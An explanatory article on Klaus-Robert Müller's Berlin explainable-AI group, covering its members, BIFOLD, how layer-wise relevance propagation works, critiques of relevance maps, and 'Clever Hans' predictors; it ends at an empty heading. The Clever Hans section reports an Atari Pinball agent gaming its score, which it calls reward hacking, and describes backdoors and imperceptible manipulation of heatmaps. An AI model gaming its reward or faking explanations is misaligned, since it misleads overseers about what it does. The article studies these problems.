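# Klaus-Robert Müller's influence through the Berlin school of explainable AI

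## Who makes up Müller's Berlin school, and what is BIFOLD's part in it?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that show how a trained model reaches its outputs. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Nobody writes its rules by hand; an algorithm adjusts the numbers until the function's outputs mostly match the right answers in a set of examples, called the training data. Developers then measure the model's accuracy on test data, which are examples kept out of training. A photo classifier built this way may output "horse" with a high score, and be right nine times in ten, without giving any reason. Its developers learn from the test how often it is right, but not what in the photograph produced the answer.

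Many such models are neural networks, which compute in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. Because there are millions of weights, nobody can tell from them why the network gave a particular answer. One remedy is a relevance map, which scores each input feature, such as a pixel, by its contribution to one prediction. Drawn over the photograph in color, the map is called a heatmap, and a person can use it to check whether the prediction was based on the animal or on something else in the frame.

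In 2015, Klaus-Robert Müller, professor of machine learning at TU Berlin, and a handful of younger colleagues published layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one of the best-known methods for computing such maps. LRP passes a model's output score backwards, layer by layer, and divides it among the input features. "Berlin school" is a descriptive label for these people and a few who joined them later, not the group's own name. Their papers list their institutions, mainly the Machine Learning Group at TU Berlin and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), a nearby applied research institute.

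### Müller's path to explanation

Müller came to explainable AI from other work. He earned a diploma in mathematical physics in 1989 and a doctorate in theoretical computer science in 1992, both at Karlsruhe. He then moved to GMD FIRST, a Berlin institute of Germany's national research center for information technology, where he began building a group for "intelligent data analysis". These dates come from *Prof. Dr. Klaus-Robert Müller*, a profile by the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD), which he co-directs. After a year in Tokyo in the laboratory of Shun-ichi Amari, who works on the mathematical foundations of AI, he headed the Berlin group from 1995 to 2008. He became a full professor at Potsdam in 2003 and took the machine learning chair at TU Berlin in 2006.

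His early reputation rested on kernel methods. A kernel is a function k that scores how similar two data points are. A kernel model predicts the answer for a new point x by adding up its weighted similarities to the training examples: f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ). The best-known kernel model is the support vector machine. *Prof. Dr. Klaus-Robert Müller*, a text by the German Research Foundation (DFG), credits him and Vladimir Vapnik with setting out the method's principles in the 1990s. That is generous to Müller, since Vapnik published the first papers on it with other colleagues.

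Like neural networks, kernel models do not show which pixels mattered, because their weights attach to whole training examples rather than to pixels. A group whose work was building kernel models therefore had a reason to want explanations before neural networks dominated the field. LRP covered both kinds of model. Fraunhofer HHI's *Research Topics* presents it as a method for neural networks and support vector machines.

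In December 2025 Müller won the DFG's 2026 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz Prize, which many consider the highest honor for researchers in Germany. The DFG cited his work on support vector machines, deep neural networks, XAI, and machine learning for physics and chemistry, and credited his more recent work with "laying the foundations" of XAI. Other juries have mostly honored his work outside XAI. The IEEE Computational Intelligence Society gave him its 2026 Neural Network Pioneer Award for "kernel-based learning". In 2024 he won the Feynman Prize for theory in nanotechnology and a Frontiers of Science Award for SchNet, a neural network that predicts properties of molecules. He also holds the Berlin Science Prize (2014), the Vodafone Innovations Award (2017) and the Hector Science Prize (2023).

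### Students and collaborators

Grégoire Montavon is the clearest example of a Müller student. He came from Lausanne with a master's degree in communication systems and defended his doctorate at TU Berlin in October 2013, with Müller, Yoshua Bengio and Léon Bottou as examiners. In his thesis, *On Layer-Wise Representations in Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, 2013), he thanks Müller as his advisor and credits him with the overall idea.

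That thesis applies kernel methods to neural networks and does not explain single predictions. Montavon built a kernel on the output of each layer, then measured how much of the information about the right answer was carried by a few leading components, and how much noise there was. In trained networks, both the noise and the number of components needed fell from layer to layer. So by 2013 Müller's group was using its older kernel methods to look inside networks one layer at a time. One of the papers behind the thesis, written with Müller and two others, has "Explanation" in its title, though it is about kernel models.

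Montavon was later first author of the 2017 paper on deep Taylor decomposition, which ties relevance scores to a standard way of approximating functions. The journal *Pattern Recognition* gave the paper its 2020 best paper award. Since April 1, 2025, he has held a BIFOLD professorship at Charité, Berlin's university hospital, where he leads a group on explainable machine learning in medicine, according to BIFOLD's *Prof. Dr. Grégoire Montavon*.

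Wojciech Samek's TU Berlin thesis, *On robust spatial filtering of EEG in nonstationary environments* (Samek, 2014), dealt with electrical recordings from the scalp whose statistics drift over time. It belongs to brain–computer interfaces, another of Müller's fields, and has no direct connection with explanation. The German National Library's record of the thesis lists Müller, Cuntai Guan and Fabien Lotte without their roles, so Müller was certainly involved and probably supervised it.

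Samek went on to build the school's second base, at HHI. He heads the AI department there, has been a professor at TU Berlin since May 2022, and is a Fellow of BIFOLD (BIFOLD, *Prof. Dr. Wojciech Samek*). Besides XAI, his program includes neural network compression and federated learning, in which many devices train one model without pooling their data.

Sebastian Lapuschkin published as Sebastian Bach until 2016, so the 2015 paper on LRP is under that name, and his 2016 papers are split between the two. He studied computer science at TU Berlin from 2007 to 2013 and received his doctorate there in 2018, with distinction, for work on XAI. The biography in the German Informatics Society's talk announcement, *Accessing the Hidden Space with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also lists a Hugo Geiger Prize for the doctorate. In early 2026 Fraunhofer HHI listed him and Samek as joint heads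 of its XAI group.

Alexander Binder, a mathematician from Humboldt University, is the other documented doctoral student. He finished his doctorate under Müller at TU Berlin in 2013. According to *Explaining the Black Box* (2025), an announcement by the AI center ScaDS.AI Dresden/Leipzig, the two worked together on explaining the predictions of neural networks and of "bag-of-words" models, which classify an image by counting the small visual patterns in it. ScaDS.AI traces LRP to that collaboration. In October 2025 the center welcomed Binder as Leipzig University's new professor for multimodal machine learning, which combines text, images, sound and other data.

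His posts in the years between are harder to date. ScaDS.AI places a post in Oslo first, followed by an assistant professorship at the Singapore University of Technology and Design from 2015 to 2020 and a second Singapore post from 2021. But BIFOLD introduced him in February 2021 as a professor at the University of Oslo, so at least part of his time in Oslo seems to have come after his first years in Singapore.

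Lukas Ruff belongs to a later generation and came to the school through anomaly detection, which involves learning what normal data look like in order to flag what deviates from them. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) lists Binder as a co-author and Marius Kloft, who had once shared an office with Montavon at TU Berlin, as last author. The Müller on that paper is Emmanuel Müller, not Klaus-Robert.

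Klaus-Robert Müller appears two years later, as one of three corresponding authors on *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020). The paper lists Ruff and Montavon as members of the TU Berlin group and Samek at HHI. TU Berlin awarded Ruff a doctorate in 2021 for a thesis that the computer science bibliography dblp lists as *Deep one-class learning* (Ruff, 2021). In 2024 he was affiliated with both TU Berlin and Aignostics, a company that applies AI to pathology. His post since then is unconfirmed.

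Müller is on record as the supervisor of Montavon and Binder, and Samek's thesis record suggests that Müller supervised him too. For Lapuschkin and Ruff, the firm ties are a TU Berlin doctorate and joint papers with Müller, so it would be too simple to call all five "Müller's students". In *Tutorial on Interpretable Machine Learning*, from a course they taught in Basel, Samek and Müller (2017) thank Montavon, Binder, Lapuschkin and Leila Arras, a researcher at HHI, as "collaborators".

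### How the group shares credit

In machine learning, the first author of a paper usually did most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher who led it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015) lists Bach and Binder first, followed by Montavon, the pathologist Frederick Klauschen, Müller and Samek. The group's other landmark paper, published in *Nature Communications* in 2019, is about "Clever Hans" predictors, models that get right answers for the wrong reasons. Lapuschkin, who published the 2015 paper under the name Bach, is again first, and Müller is last.

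Author order rotates in the same way across the wider record. Lapuschkin's publication list at Fraunhofer HHI contains twelve papers and chapters from 2015 to 2019 with all five original names: Müller, Montavon, Samek, Binder and Lapuschkin (or Bach). Lapuschkin is first on four of them, Binder and Montavon on three each, and Samek on two. Müller is never first, but he is last on seven, and Samek is last on the other five.

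By the usual convention for author order, these papers come from a small team with changing lead authors and two senior ones. Samek was last author on the 2015 paper only a year after his own doctorate, so leadership of the work had begun to shift toward HHI from the start. People sometimes call LRP "Müller's method", which leaves out the paper's first author.

The group also worked to bring other researchers together on the topic. Fraunhofer HHI's page *Prof. Dr. Wojciech Samek* lists workshops on interpretation in Barcelona and Taipei in 2016, another at the NIPS machine learning conference in 2017, and many tutorials at conferences on signal processing, computer vision and medical imaging. Two edited books developed alongside these events.

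The first, *Explainable AI: Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* (2019), takes most of its title from the 2017 workshop. Samek was its lead editor. He and Müller wrote an opening chapter, *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and the five original authors contributed an overview of LRP.

The second book, *xxAI – Beyond Explainable AI* (2022), followed a 2020 workshop on extending XAI beyond deep models and classifiers. Only two of its six editors, Müller and Samek, were from Berlin (Holzinger, Goebel and colleagues, 2022). In the preface, the editors wanted XAI to be used more systematically to improve models, and a better idea of what kind of theory the field needs. Editing such books gave the Berlin group a say in what counted as the field and placed their own method beside other people's in books newcomers would read. It is harder to measure how much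 the books changed anyone's research.

### BIFOLD: a late arrival with a broad remit

BIFOLD came from the merger of two centers at TU Berlin that Müller had helped to direct, the Berlin Big Data Center and the Berlin Center for Machine Learning. Federal project money had supported the first since 2014 and the second since 2018. Bernstein Network's *Novel cutting-edge AI research Centre in Berlin is funded with millions* (2020) reported that the federal government and the State of Berlin announced the merger on January 15, 2020. The federal research ministry added 18 million euros, which brought its support for 2019 to 2022 to more than 32 million, and Berlin promised eight new AI professorships at TU Berlin and Freie Universität.

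The more important change came on July 1, 2022, when BIFOLD moved from project money, which runs out, to permanent funding of 22 million euros a year, half from the federal government and half from the State of Berlin. BIFOLD's *Multi-Million funding for AI research "Made In Berlin"* describes this as part of a national scheme that gives five AI centers about 100 million euros a year in total. Charité joined as institutional partner the same year. At the ceremony that September, described in BIFOLD's *More AI for Berlin*, Charité's chief executive, Heyo Kroemer, spoke mostly about putting clinical data in order, which hospitals must do before they can use any model, explainable or not.

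The 22 million euros fund more than XAI. BIFOLD was founded to combine machine learning with data management, the study of how to store, process and query very large data sets, and Müller directs it with the database researcher Volker Markl. Its machine learning research covers molecules, brain signals and medicine as well as explanation. In April, BIFOLD appointed three deputy directors, who specialize in satellite data, computer security and medical AI (BIFOLD, 2026).

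The Berlin group made its name in explanation before the merger that formed BIFOLD, with the LRP paper in 2015 and the Clever Hans paper in 2019. BIFOLD was therefore not the hub of the work in those years, though people now often describe it that way. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) lists Samek and Lapuschkin at HHI, Montavon and Müller at TU Berlin, and Binder in Singapore.

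Yet BIFOLD's *Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains*, a press text of July 2025, credits the 2015 method to researchers at "TU Berlin/BIFOLD" and HHI. This is probably an innocent mistake, with the press office using Müller's and Samek's current affiliations for earlier work. The Big Data Center of 2014 could, at a stretch, count as BIFOLD under an older name, but this argument does not appear in the press text. Fraunhofer HHI claims the method for its own group "together with collaborators from TU Berlin and the University of Oslo". The mention of Oslo looks like the same kind of mistake, since Binder had a Singapore address in 2016.

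The word "hub" has been more accurate since 2020, though it still doesn't describe all of the work. Much of the daily work on explanation happens at HHI, where the XAI group had 26 members besides its two heads in early 2026, and Binder is in Leipzig. Joint announcements can also make BIFOLD's share look larger than the author lists do. In 2023 BIFOLD presented the method Concept Relevance Propagation as a result of its long collaboration with HHI. The seven authors include Samek and Lapuschkin but not Müller or Montavon, and Lapuschkin explained the method in the announcement as an HHI group head.

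A 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* is better evidence of the institute's role. It looked for faulty strategies in foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. Fraunhofer HHI's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists it with Ruff, Samek, Müller and Montavon among the authors. By then, BIFOLD had also run its own project on explaining generative models.

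BIFOLD's most concrete contribution is Montavon's chair, which gives a research group on explanation a place inside a hospital and funding that does not depend on the next grant. BIFOLD describes the chair as one of several professorships planned at Charité. The institute's name also appears on work by larger medical teams. In November 2025 it announced a lung cancer study involving BIFOLD, TU Berlin, Charité, the university hospital in Cologne, LMU Munich and Aignostics. A July 2026 paper on an explainable model of cancer risk has 70 authors, including Müller and Montavon. The medical connection predates BIFOLD, since Klauschen, a pathologist who is also one of the 70, had already worked on the 2015 LRP paper.

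## How does layer-wise relevance propagation work, and can its explanations be trusted?

### Explaining single decisions before LRP

Müller was working on explanations of single decisions several years before LRP. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009), on which Müller was last author, proposed using the gradient of the model's output. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per input feature, each measuring how fast the output would rise if that feature increased slightly.

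Their main example came from drug discovery. They trained a kernel-based model on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict which ones cause mutations, then computed gradients for another 4,512. The input features were counts of 142 molecular substructures. Chemists already knew that ten of these were toxic, and the gradients for nine of the ten were mostly positive. The gradients also reflected a known exception: epoxides usually make a compound mutagenic, but not in steroids, where the gradients were just below zero.

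In 2013, two groups produced similar explanations for deep networks that classify photographs. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the slope, or gradient, of the class score for every pixel and credited Baehrens and colleagues with "a similar technique". Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, projected a network's internal activity back onto the pixels. They also slid a gray square across each photo and recorded the network's output at every position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but not the ball beside it, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". Guided Backpropagation, a 2014 method, computes gradients but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network.

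Baehrens and colleagues cited work from 2007 and 2008 that explained single predictions of neural networks by changing or leaving out inputs, so LRP was not "the first method to systematically explain the decisions of neural networks", as the 2025 press text from BIFOLD and Fraunhofer HHI claims. Fraunhofer HHI's own page, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, just calls it "a new method".

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a model's output among the pixels of the input image, and it works for many kinds of neural network and kernel model. The 2015 paper cites an earlier method that divided the output exactly, but only for a special case of the bag-of-words model.

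Dividing a model's output among its inputs can give a different answer from computing slopes. Take the model f = 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2. The gradient gives slopes of 3 and 1, so x₁ looks more important, yet the whole output of 2 comes from x₂. Slopes can also vanish where they would be most useful. Baehrens and colleagues pointed out that the gradient is zero wherever the model's confidence peaks.

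### Passing relevance backwards

In a neural network, neuron j receives a contribution zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ from each neuron i in the layer below, where aᵢ is the output of neuron i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection. Neuron j adds up these contributions, usually along with a constant called the bias.

LRP starts with an ordinary prediction and keeps all these numbers. The score f(x) of the class to be explained becomes the relevance of the output neuron. Each neuron j then splits its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, and each neuron i in the layer below adds up what it receives:

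Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ

The sum in the denominator runs over all inputs of neuron j, so the fractions of j's relevance assigned to those inputs add up to 1. The total relevance is therefore the same in both layers: Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ. Repeating the step down to the pixels gives f(x) = … = Σₚ Rₚ, where p runs over the pixels. This property, called conservation, is often only approximate in practice because some relevance is also assigned to the bias.

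A positive score marks evidence for the class, and a negative score marks evidence against it. Blank areas can also be evidence. When Bach and colleagues applied LRP to handwritten digits, the gap at the top of a "4" received positive relevance for the class "4" and negative relevance for the class "9", since a 9 has a stroke there.

The plain rule produces large, unstable scores when the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 5 and its three inputs contribute 2, 1 and −2.9, which sum to 0.1. The rule divides each contribution by that sum and multiplies by the relevance, giving scores of 100, 50 and −145. These add up to 5, but each is far larger in magnitude than the relevance being distributed. Changing the third contribution to −2.8 would roughly halve all three scores.

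Bach and colleagues offered two remedies. The first adds a small number, called a stabilizer, to move the denominator away from zero. With a stabilizer of 0.4, the scores shrink to 20, 10 and −29, which add up to 1, so four-fifths of the relevance has disappeared. The second treats positive and negative contributions separately. The positive ones share α times the relevance and the negative ones share β times the relevance, with α + β = 1. This keeps the total intact.

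| Rule | Input contributing 2 | Input contributing 1 | Input contributing −2.9 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | 50 | −145 | 5 |
| Stabilizer of 0.4 | 20 | 10 | −29 | 1 |
| α = 2, β = −1 | 6.7 | 3.3 | −5 | 5 |
| α = 1, β = 0 (positive-only) | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0 | 5 |

The plain rule is equivalent to a gradient method in networks that have no biases and use ReLU neurons, a common type that output their sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the relevance of each neuron j in one layer is its output aⱼ times the slope of f with respect to aⱼ. For an active neuron, aⱼ equals the denominator in the rule, so the two cancel. The relevance of neuron i in the layer below is then aᵢ times the slope of f with respect to aᵢ. The same holds in every layer down to the pixels, where the relevance is the pixel's value times the slope of f with respect to that value. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf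 (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, therefore count the plain rule among the gradient methods, and LRP differs from those methods in these networks only through its other rules.

### How to choose a rule

The table lists four answers for the same neuron, and the definition of LRP doesn't determine which one to use. Bach and colleagues defined the method by constraints, mainly conservation, and explicitly allowed different algorithms that satisfy them.

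Conservation alone is a weak requirement. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015; journal version 2017), Montavon, Bach and colleagues gave two absurd maps that meet it. One spreads the score evenly over all pixels, and the other assigns the whole score to the first pixel. They admitted that the choice of rules had been "mainly heuristic" and set out to derive rules from a more basic principle.

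They started from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function using its slopes at a nearby reference point. If f is zero at the reference point x̃, then f(x) is roughly the sum over pixels of each pixel's slope at x̃ times the difference xₚ − x̃ₚ. Each term in the sum can serve as that pixel's relevance. For a network that detects buildings, a good reference point would be the same photo with the building blurred out.

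Finding such a point for a whole deep network is slow and sometimes impossible, so Montavon and his co-authors expanded one neuron at a time, which is why they called the method deep Taylor decomposition. The rule depends on where one looks for the reference point. For inputs from a ReLU layer, which cannot be negative, they shrank only those with positive weights until the neuron's output reached zero. Only those inputs differ from the reference point, so only they receive relevance, in proportion to their contributions. This gives the positive-only rule in the last row of the table. Pixels, which have both a minimum and a maximum value, need a slightly different rule.

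This is a better reason for a rule than habit, but it doesn't prove that the rule is right, because the reference point still has to be chosen. The proofs also cover only networks with a single layer of nonlinear neurons. In deeper networks, a neuron's relevance depends on everything above it, and the derivation needs an extra assumption about the form of that dependence.

### Testing a map by destroying pixels

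A map can look convincing without being right, so the group also looked for a test that doesn't rely on human judgment. If a map correctly marks the pixels that matter, destroying those pixels first should make the classifier's score fall quickly. Bach and colleagues tested this by inverting pixels in images of handwritten digits. Inverting the pixels with the highest relevance scores soon ruined the prediction and could turn a 3 into an 8, whereas inverting those with scores near zero had little effect.

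Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to photographs. They divided each image into 9-by-9-pixel squares, ranked the squares by relevance, and replaced the top 100, one after another, with random colors. These squares covered 15.7% of the image. They did this with 5,040 images from each of three data sets and measured the average drop in the score.

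LRP maps produced the largest drop on all three data sets, ahead of Zeiler and Fergus's method and of plain gradients. On one data set, the gradient maps did worse than destroying squares in random order. LRP with a stabilizer did slightly better than LRP with α = 2 and β = −1.

The inventors of LRP designed this test, but it doesn't depend on conservation, so it doesn't obviously favor their method. The more serious problem is that a photo full of random squares is unlike the images the network was trained on, so the score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the evidence is gone. A stricter version of the test retrains the network on the damaged images. Sixt and colleagues would have found it of little use, though, since they noted that Guided Backpropagation and a gradient method did equally badly on it, both worse than random.

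### Maps that ignore part of the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a different test. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and recomputed the map at each step. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. Plain gradients passed the test, but Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that involves no learning.

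Unlike Adebayo and colleagues, Sixt and colleagues at Freie Universität Berlin reported a failure of LRP. They tested several LRP rules on 200 images per network and found that maps from the positive-only rule and the rule with α = 2 and β = −1 depended little on the later layers. The plain rule did not have this problem. For one photo, the positive-only rule gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

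This happens because, under the positive-only rule, each layer mixes the relevance from the layer above using only positive shares, and repeated mixing erases differences. Take, for example, a network with two neurons in every layer. The first neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. All the relevance for "cat" starts at the first neuron, and all the relevance for "dog" at the second. One layer down, the first neuron holds 70% of the relevance for "cat" and 40% for "dog". After two layers the figures are 61% and 52%, and after five both are about 57%, so the class being explained has almost no effect on the pattern.

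Negative shares can prevent this, but Sixt and colleagues found that settings with enough negative relevance also gave noisy maps. That is a problem for LRP, whose clean heatmaps are part of its appeal. The findings are also a problem for deep Taylor decomposition, because the most carefully derived rule is among those that lose the most information.

Despite these results, LRP succeeded in the pixel-destroying test, probably in part because most photos in the standard data sets show a single main object. A map that finds this object will do well on the test, even if it would look the same for every class.

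Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), including Lapuschkin, Montavon, Müller and Samek, replied for the LRP group in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They first argued that the test favors noisy maps. The test compares maps before and after randomization using a standard measure of image similarity, and they proved that maps of pure noise get nearly the best possible result. Gradient maps are noisy, which helps them pass.

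Their second argument is that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, changing the higher layers can't make the grass relevant, so a faithful map should leave it blank before and after randomization. They also repeated a pixel-covering test, this time with blurred patches, and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient methods that do better on the randomization test.

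Other work supports part of this reply. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the result of the randomization test depended on the task, and Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version. Sixt and colleagues confirmed a bug in the original code that had made some of its maps seem to change less than they did. Researchers still use the test, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but it is a poor way to rank methods.

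Neither argument in the reply defends the positive-only rule against the matching cat and dog maps, which came from a trained network with its weights intact. In practice, the Berlin group now mixes rules. In one experiment, Binder and colleagues used the plain rule in the last layers and rules that favor positive contributions in earlier ones. Sixt and colleagues had tested an earlier mixture of this kind. In one network, the later layers did affect the maps, though mostly by making them stronger or weaker in places. In a deeper network, the problem remained.

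*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such heatmaps show which input information the network used, rather than scoring each input. If that is right, a heatmap can still point to the evidence, but its numbers are not shares of the output, and conservation loses most of its meaning.

### Manipulated maps and irrelevant features

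Müller also co-authored one of the more damaging results about explanations. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed that hardly visible changes to an image could turn the explanation into almost anything while leaving the network's output about the same. In one case, the heatmap displayed the words "this explanation was manipulated".

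This is possible because a function's slope can change a lot while its value barely changes. The function sin(100x)/100 stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but its slope varies between −1 and 1. Dombrowski and colleagues derived a limit on how far explanations can shift and proposed defenses. Their result doesn't mean that maps of untouched images are wrong. It matters most where someone has a motive to cheat, such as a company that submits heatmaps to show its model is fair.

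Even when nobody has tampered with anything, a map can give high relevance to a feature that has no connection with the right answer. Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and colleagues, also in Berlin, have pressed this objection. For example, one sensor might record a signal plus noise, while a second records only the noise. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the readings are 4 and 3, and the output is 4 − 3 = 1. LRP gives the sensors relevance of 4 and −3, although the second one carries no information about the signal.

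Whether this is an error depends on what the map is for. The model uses the second sensor, and its output would change without it. A developer who wants to know what a model relies on, such as one whose horse classifier depends on a copyright mark, needs to see this. But a doctor who reads the same map as a list of body regions affected by a disease would be misled.

In a 2018 paper, Pieter-Jan Kindermans, Müller and others showed that LRP gives incorrect explanations for linear models with noisy inputs. They proposed PatternAttribution, which uses the statistics of the data to separate signal from noise. But when Sixt and colleagues tested PatternAttribution, they found that it also lost information from the later layers.

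*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of relevance maps to choices that papers leave unstated. With LRP, the most important choice is which rule to use in each layer, and a heatmap is hard to judge if the paper doesn't report this. It is also easy to compute a second map for a rival class and see whether it differs, and to alter the highlighted region and see whether the score falls.

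## What is a Clever Hans predictor, and how did the term spread?

Clever Hans was a Berlin horse who became a sensation in the early 1900s because he seemed to do arithmetic. When his owner or a visitor asked a question, Hans tapped out the answer with a hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found through controlled experiments that Hans was responding to slight changes in posture and expression that his questioners made unintentionally. When he couldn't see a human face, he couldn't answer. The trick lasted so long partly because the cues were nearly undetectable, as the music researcher Bob Sturm (2016) explains in *The "Horse" Inside*.

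A Clever Hans predictor is a model that gives right answers by relying on a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the collected data but not in the task. Ordinary testing often misses this because developers usually take their test data from the same collection, where the link also holds. Pfungst could hide the questioner from the horse, but doing the same with a model requires knowing which cue to hide, and a relevance map can suggest one.

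### The copyright tag

The Berlin group's best-known example first appeared in *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), which compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarizes small patches from the whole image as statistics and passes them to a support vector machine, and the other was a deep neural network. On horses they were almost equal, with average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks pictures of a class above the rest) of 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network. Over all 20 classes the network was well ahead, by 72% to 60%.

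In the LRP heatmaps for horses, the network's relevance was on the animal, while almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's was in the bottom-left corner, where the picture had a small copyright tag. The Fisher vector classifier had milder versions of the same problem with other classes. For boats, its relevance was mostly on the water. For sheep, it was on the texture of the wool, whereas the network's followed the animal's outline.

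Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, added the name "Clever Hans" and more experiments. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. Cutting it out considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but hardly affected that of the network, whose heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits are better evidence than the heatmap because they show an effect on the output whether or not LRP divides relevance correctly.

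The tag can't account for the whole score, though. Four-fifths of the horse pictures don't have one, so the classifier must have used other cues too. The comparison with the network was also less even than it looks. The Fisher vector classifier learned from the 2007 photographs, but the network was trained on other images and then fine-tuned on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC, so it may have had little opportunity to learn the tag.

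### Pinball and Breakout

Lapuschkin and colleagues also computed heatmaps for neural networks that had learned to play Atari games. In Pinball, the network scored better than humans, but after long training its heatmaps highlighted a few high-scoring switches and no longer the flippers. The reason was visible in the recorded games, where the network moved the ball over one switch four times to activate a score multiplier, then kept nudging the table so that the ball passed back and forth over a switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine would probably have registered a tilt and ended the turn.

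The result for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, was more favorable to the network. The researchers tracked the average relevance of the pixels in each object, relative to the whole screen, over six training runs. The ball and paddle mattered early on. Later, relevance moved toward the corners, where the network had learned to dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it, as good human players do.

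### Sorting heatmaps by strategy

Someone had to look at individual heatmaps to find the tag, which is slow when a data set has thousands of pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore proposed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters many relevance maps to find the different strategies that a model uses. It has four main steps:

1. Compute an LRP map for each picture of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to one small, uniform size.
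3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering.
4. Estimate how many distinct groups there are, and show them to a person.

Spectral clustering links every map to the maps that resemble it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give one common formula for the strength of the link between maps hᵢ and hⱼ: sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²). The strength is 1 for identical maps and approaches 0 as they become less alike, and σ controls how quickly it falls. The algorithm collects the link strengths in a matrix S and computes the eigenvalues of I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix and D contains the total link strength of each map. If the maps formed four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups always have some links between them, so the analyst looks for a large jump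 from one eigenvalue to the next, called an eigengap.

SpRAy produced four clusters for the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. In one, the relevance lay on a horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it lay on the copyright tag, with one cluster for portrait-format pictures and one for landscape. These two clusters reflect a single strategy, but SpRAy separated them because it compares where relevance lies, and the tag's position depends on the picture's format. A person still has to work out what each cluster means, so Lapuschkin and colleagues rightly call the method "semi-automated".

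SpRAy was most useful on the neural network, which had seemed to be the sound model. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of other pictures. In airplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue. The eigengaps for "airplane" suggested that the network used very distinct strategies, one of which relied on the padding. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

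In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), Bykov, Höhne and colleagues later used SpRAy on a single image. A Bayesian network has a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set, so they drew many sets of weights, computed a map for each and clustered the maps. For one picture of trousers, this produced seven clusters.

### Does one name fit all these cases?

The copyright tag is a clear case of a spurious correlation. It has nothing to do with horses and was in the pictures only because of how people had collected them. The padding is almost as clear a case. Blue sky does go with airplanes, but the researchers turned it into an artificial border pattern when they prepared the images.

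Pinball is different because the network learned by playing rather than from labeled pictures, and the points it scored were real under the program's rules. Those rules allowed something their designers hadn't intended, and AI researchers usually call exploiting such a gap specification gaming or reward hacking. Lapuschkin and colleagues described the three cases more loosely, as "'Clever Hans' strategies or undesired behaviors". The looser phrase is better for Pinball, since fixing the problem would mean changing the game or its scoring, and removing a misleading cue from the data wouldn't help.

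A cue that an attacker plants on purpose is called a backdoor. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) explain that a backdoor typically overrides the genuine features of an image, whereas a Clever Hans cue appears beside them and has a weaker influence, which makes it harder to detect. They add that whether a feature counts as a Clever Hans cue often depends on what an expert expects of the model.

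### Where the term came from and who uses it

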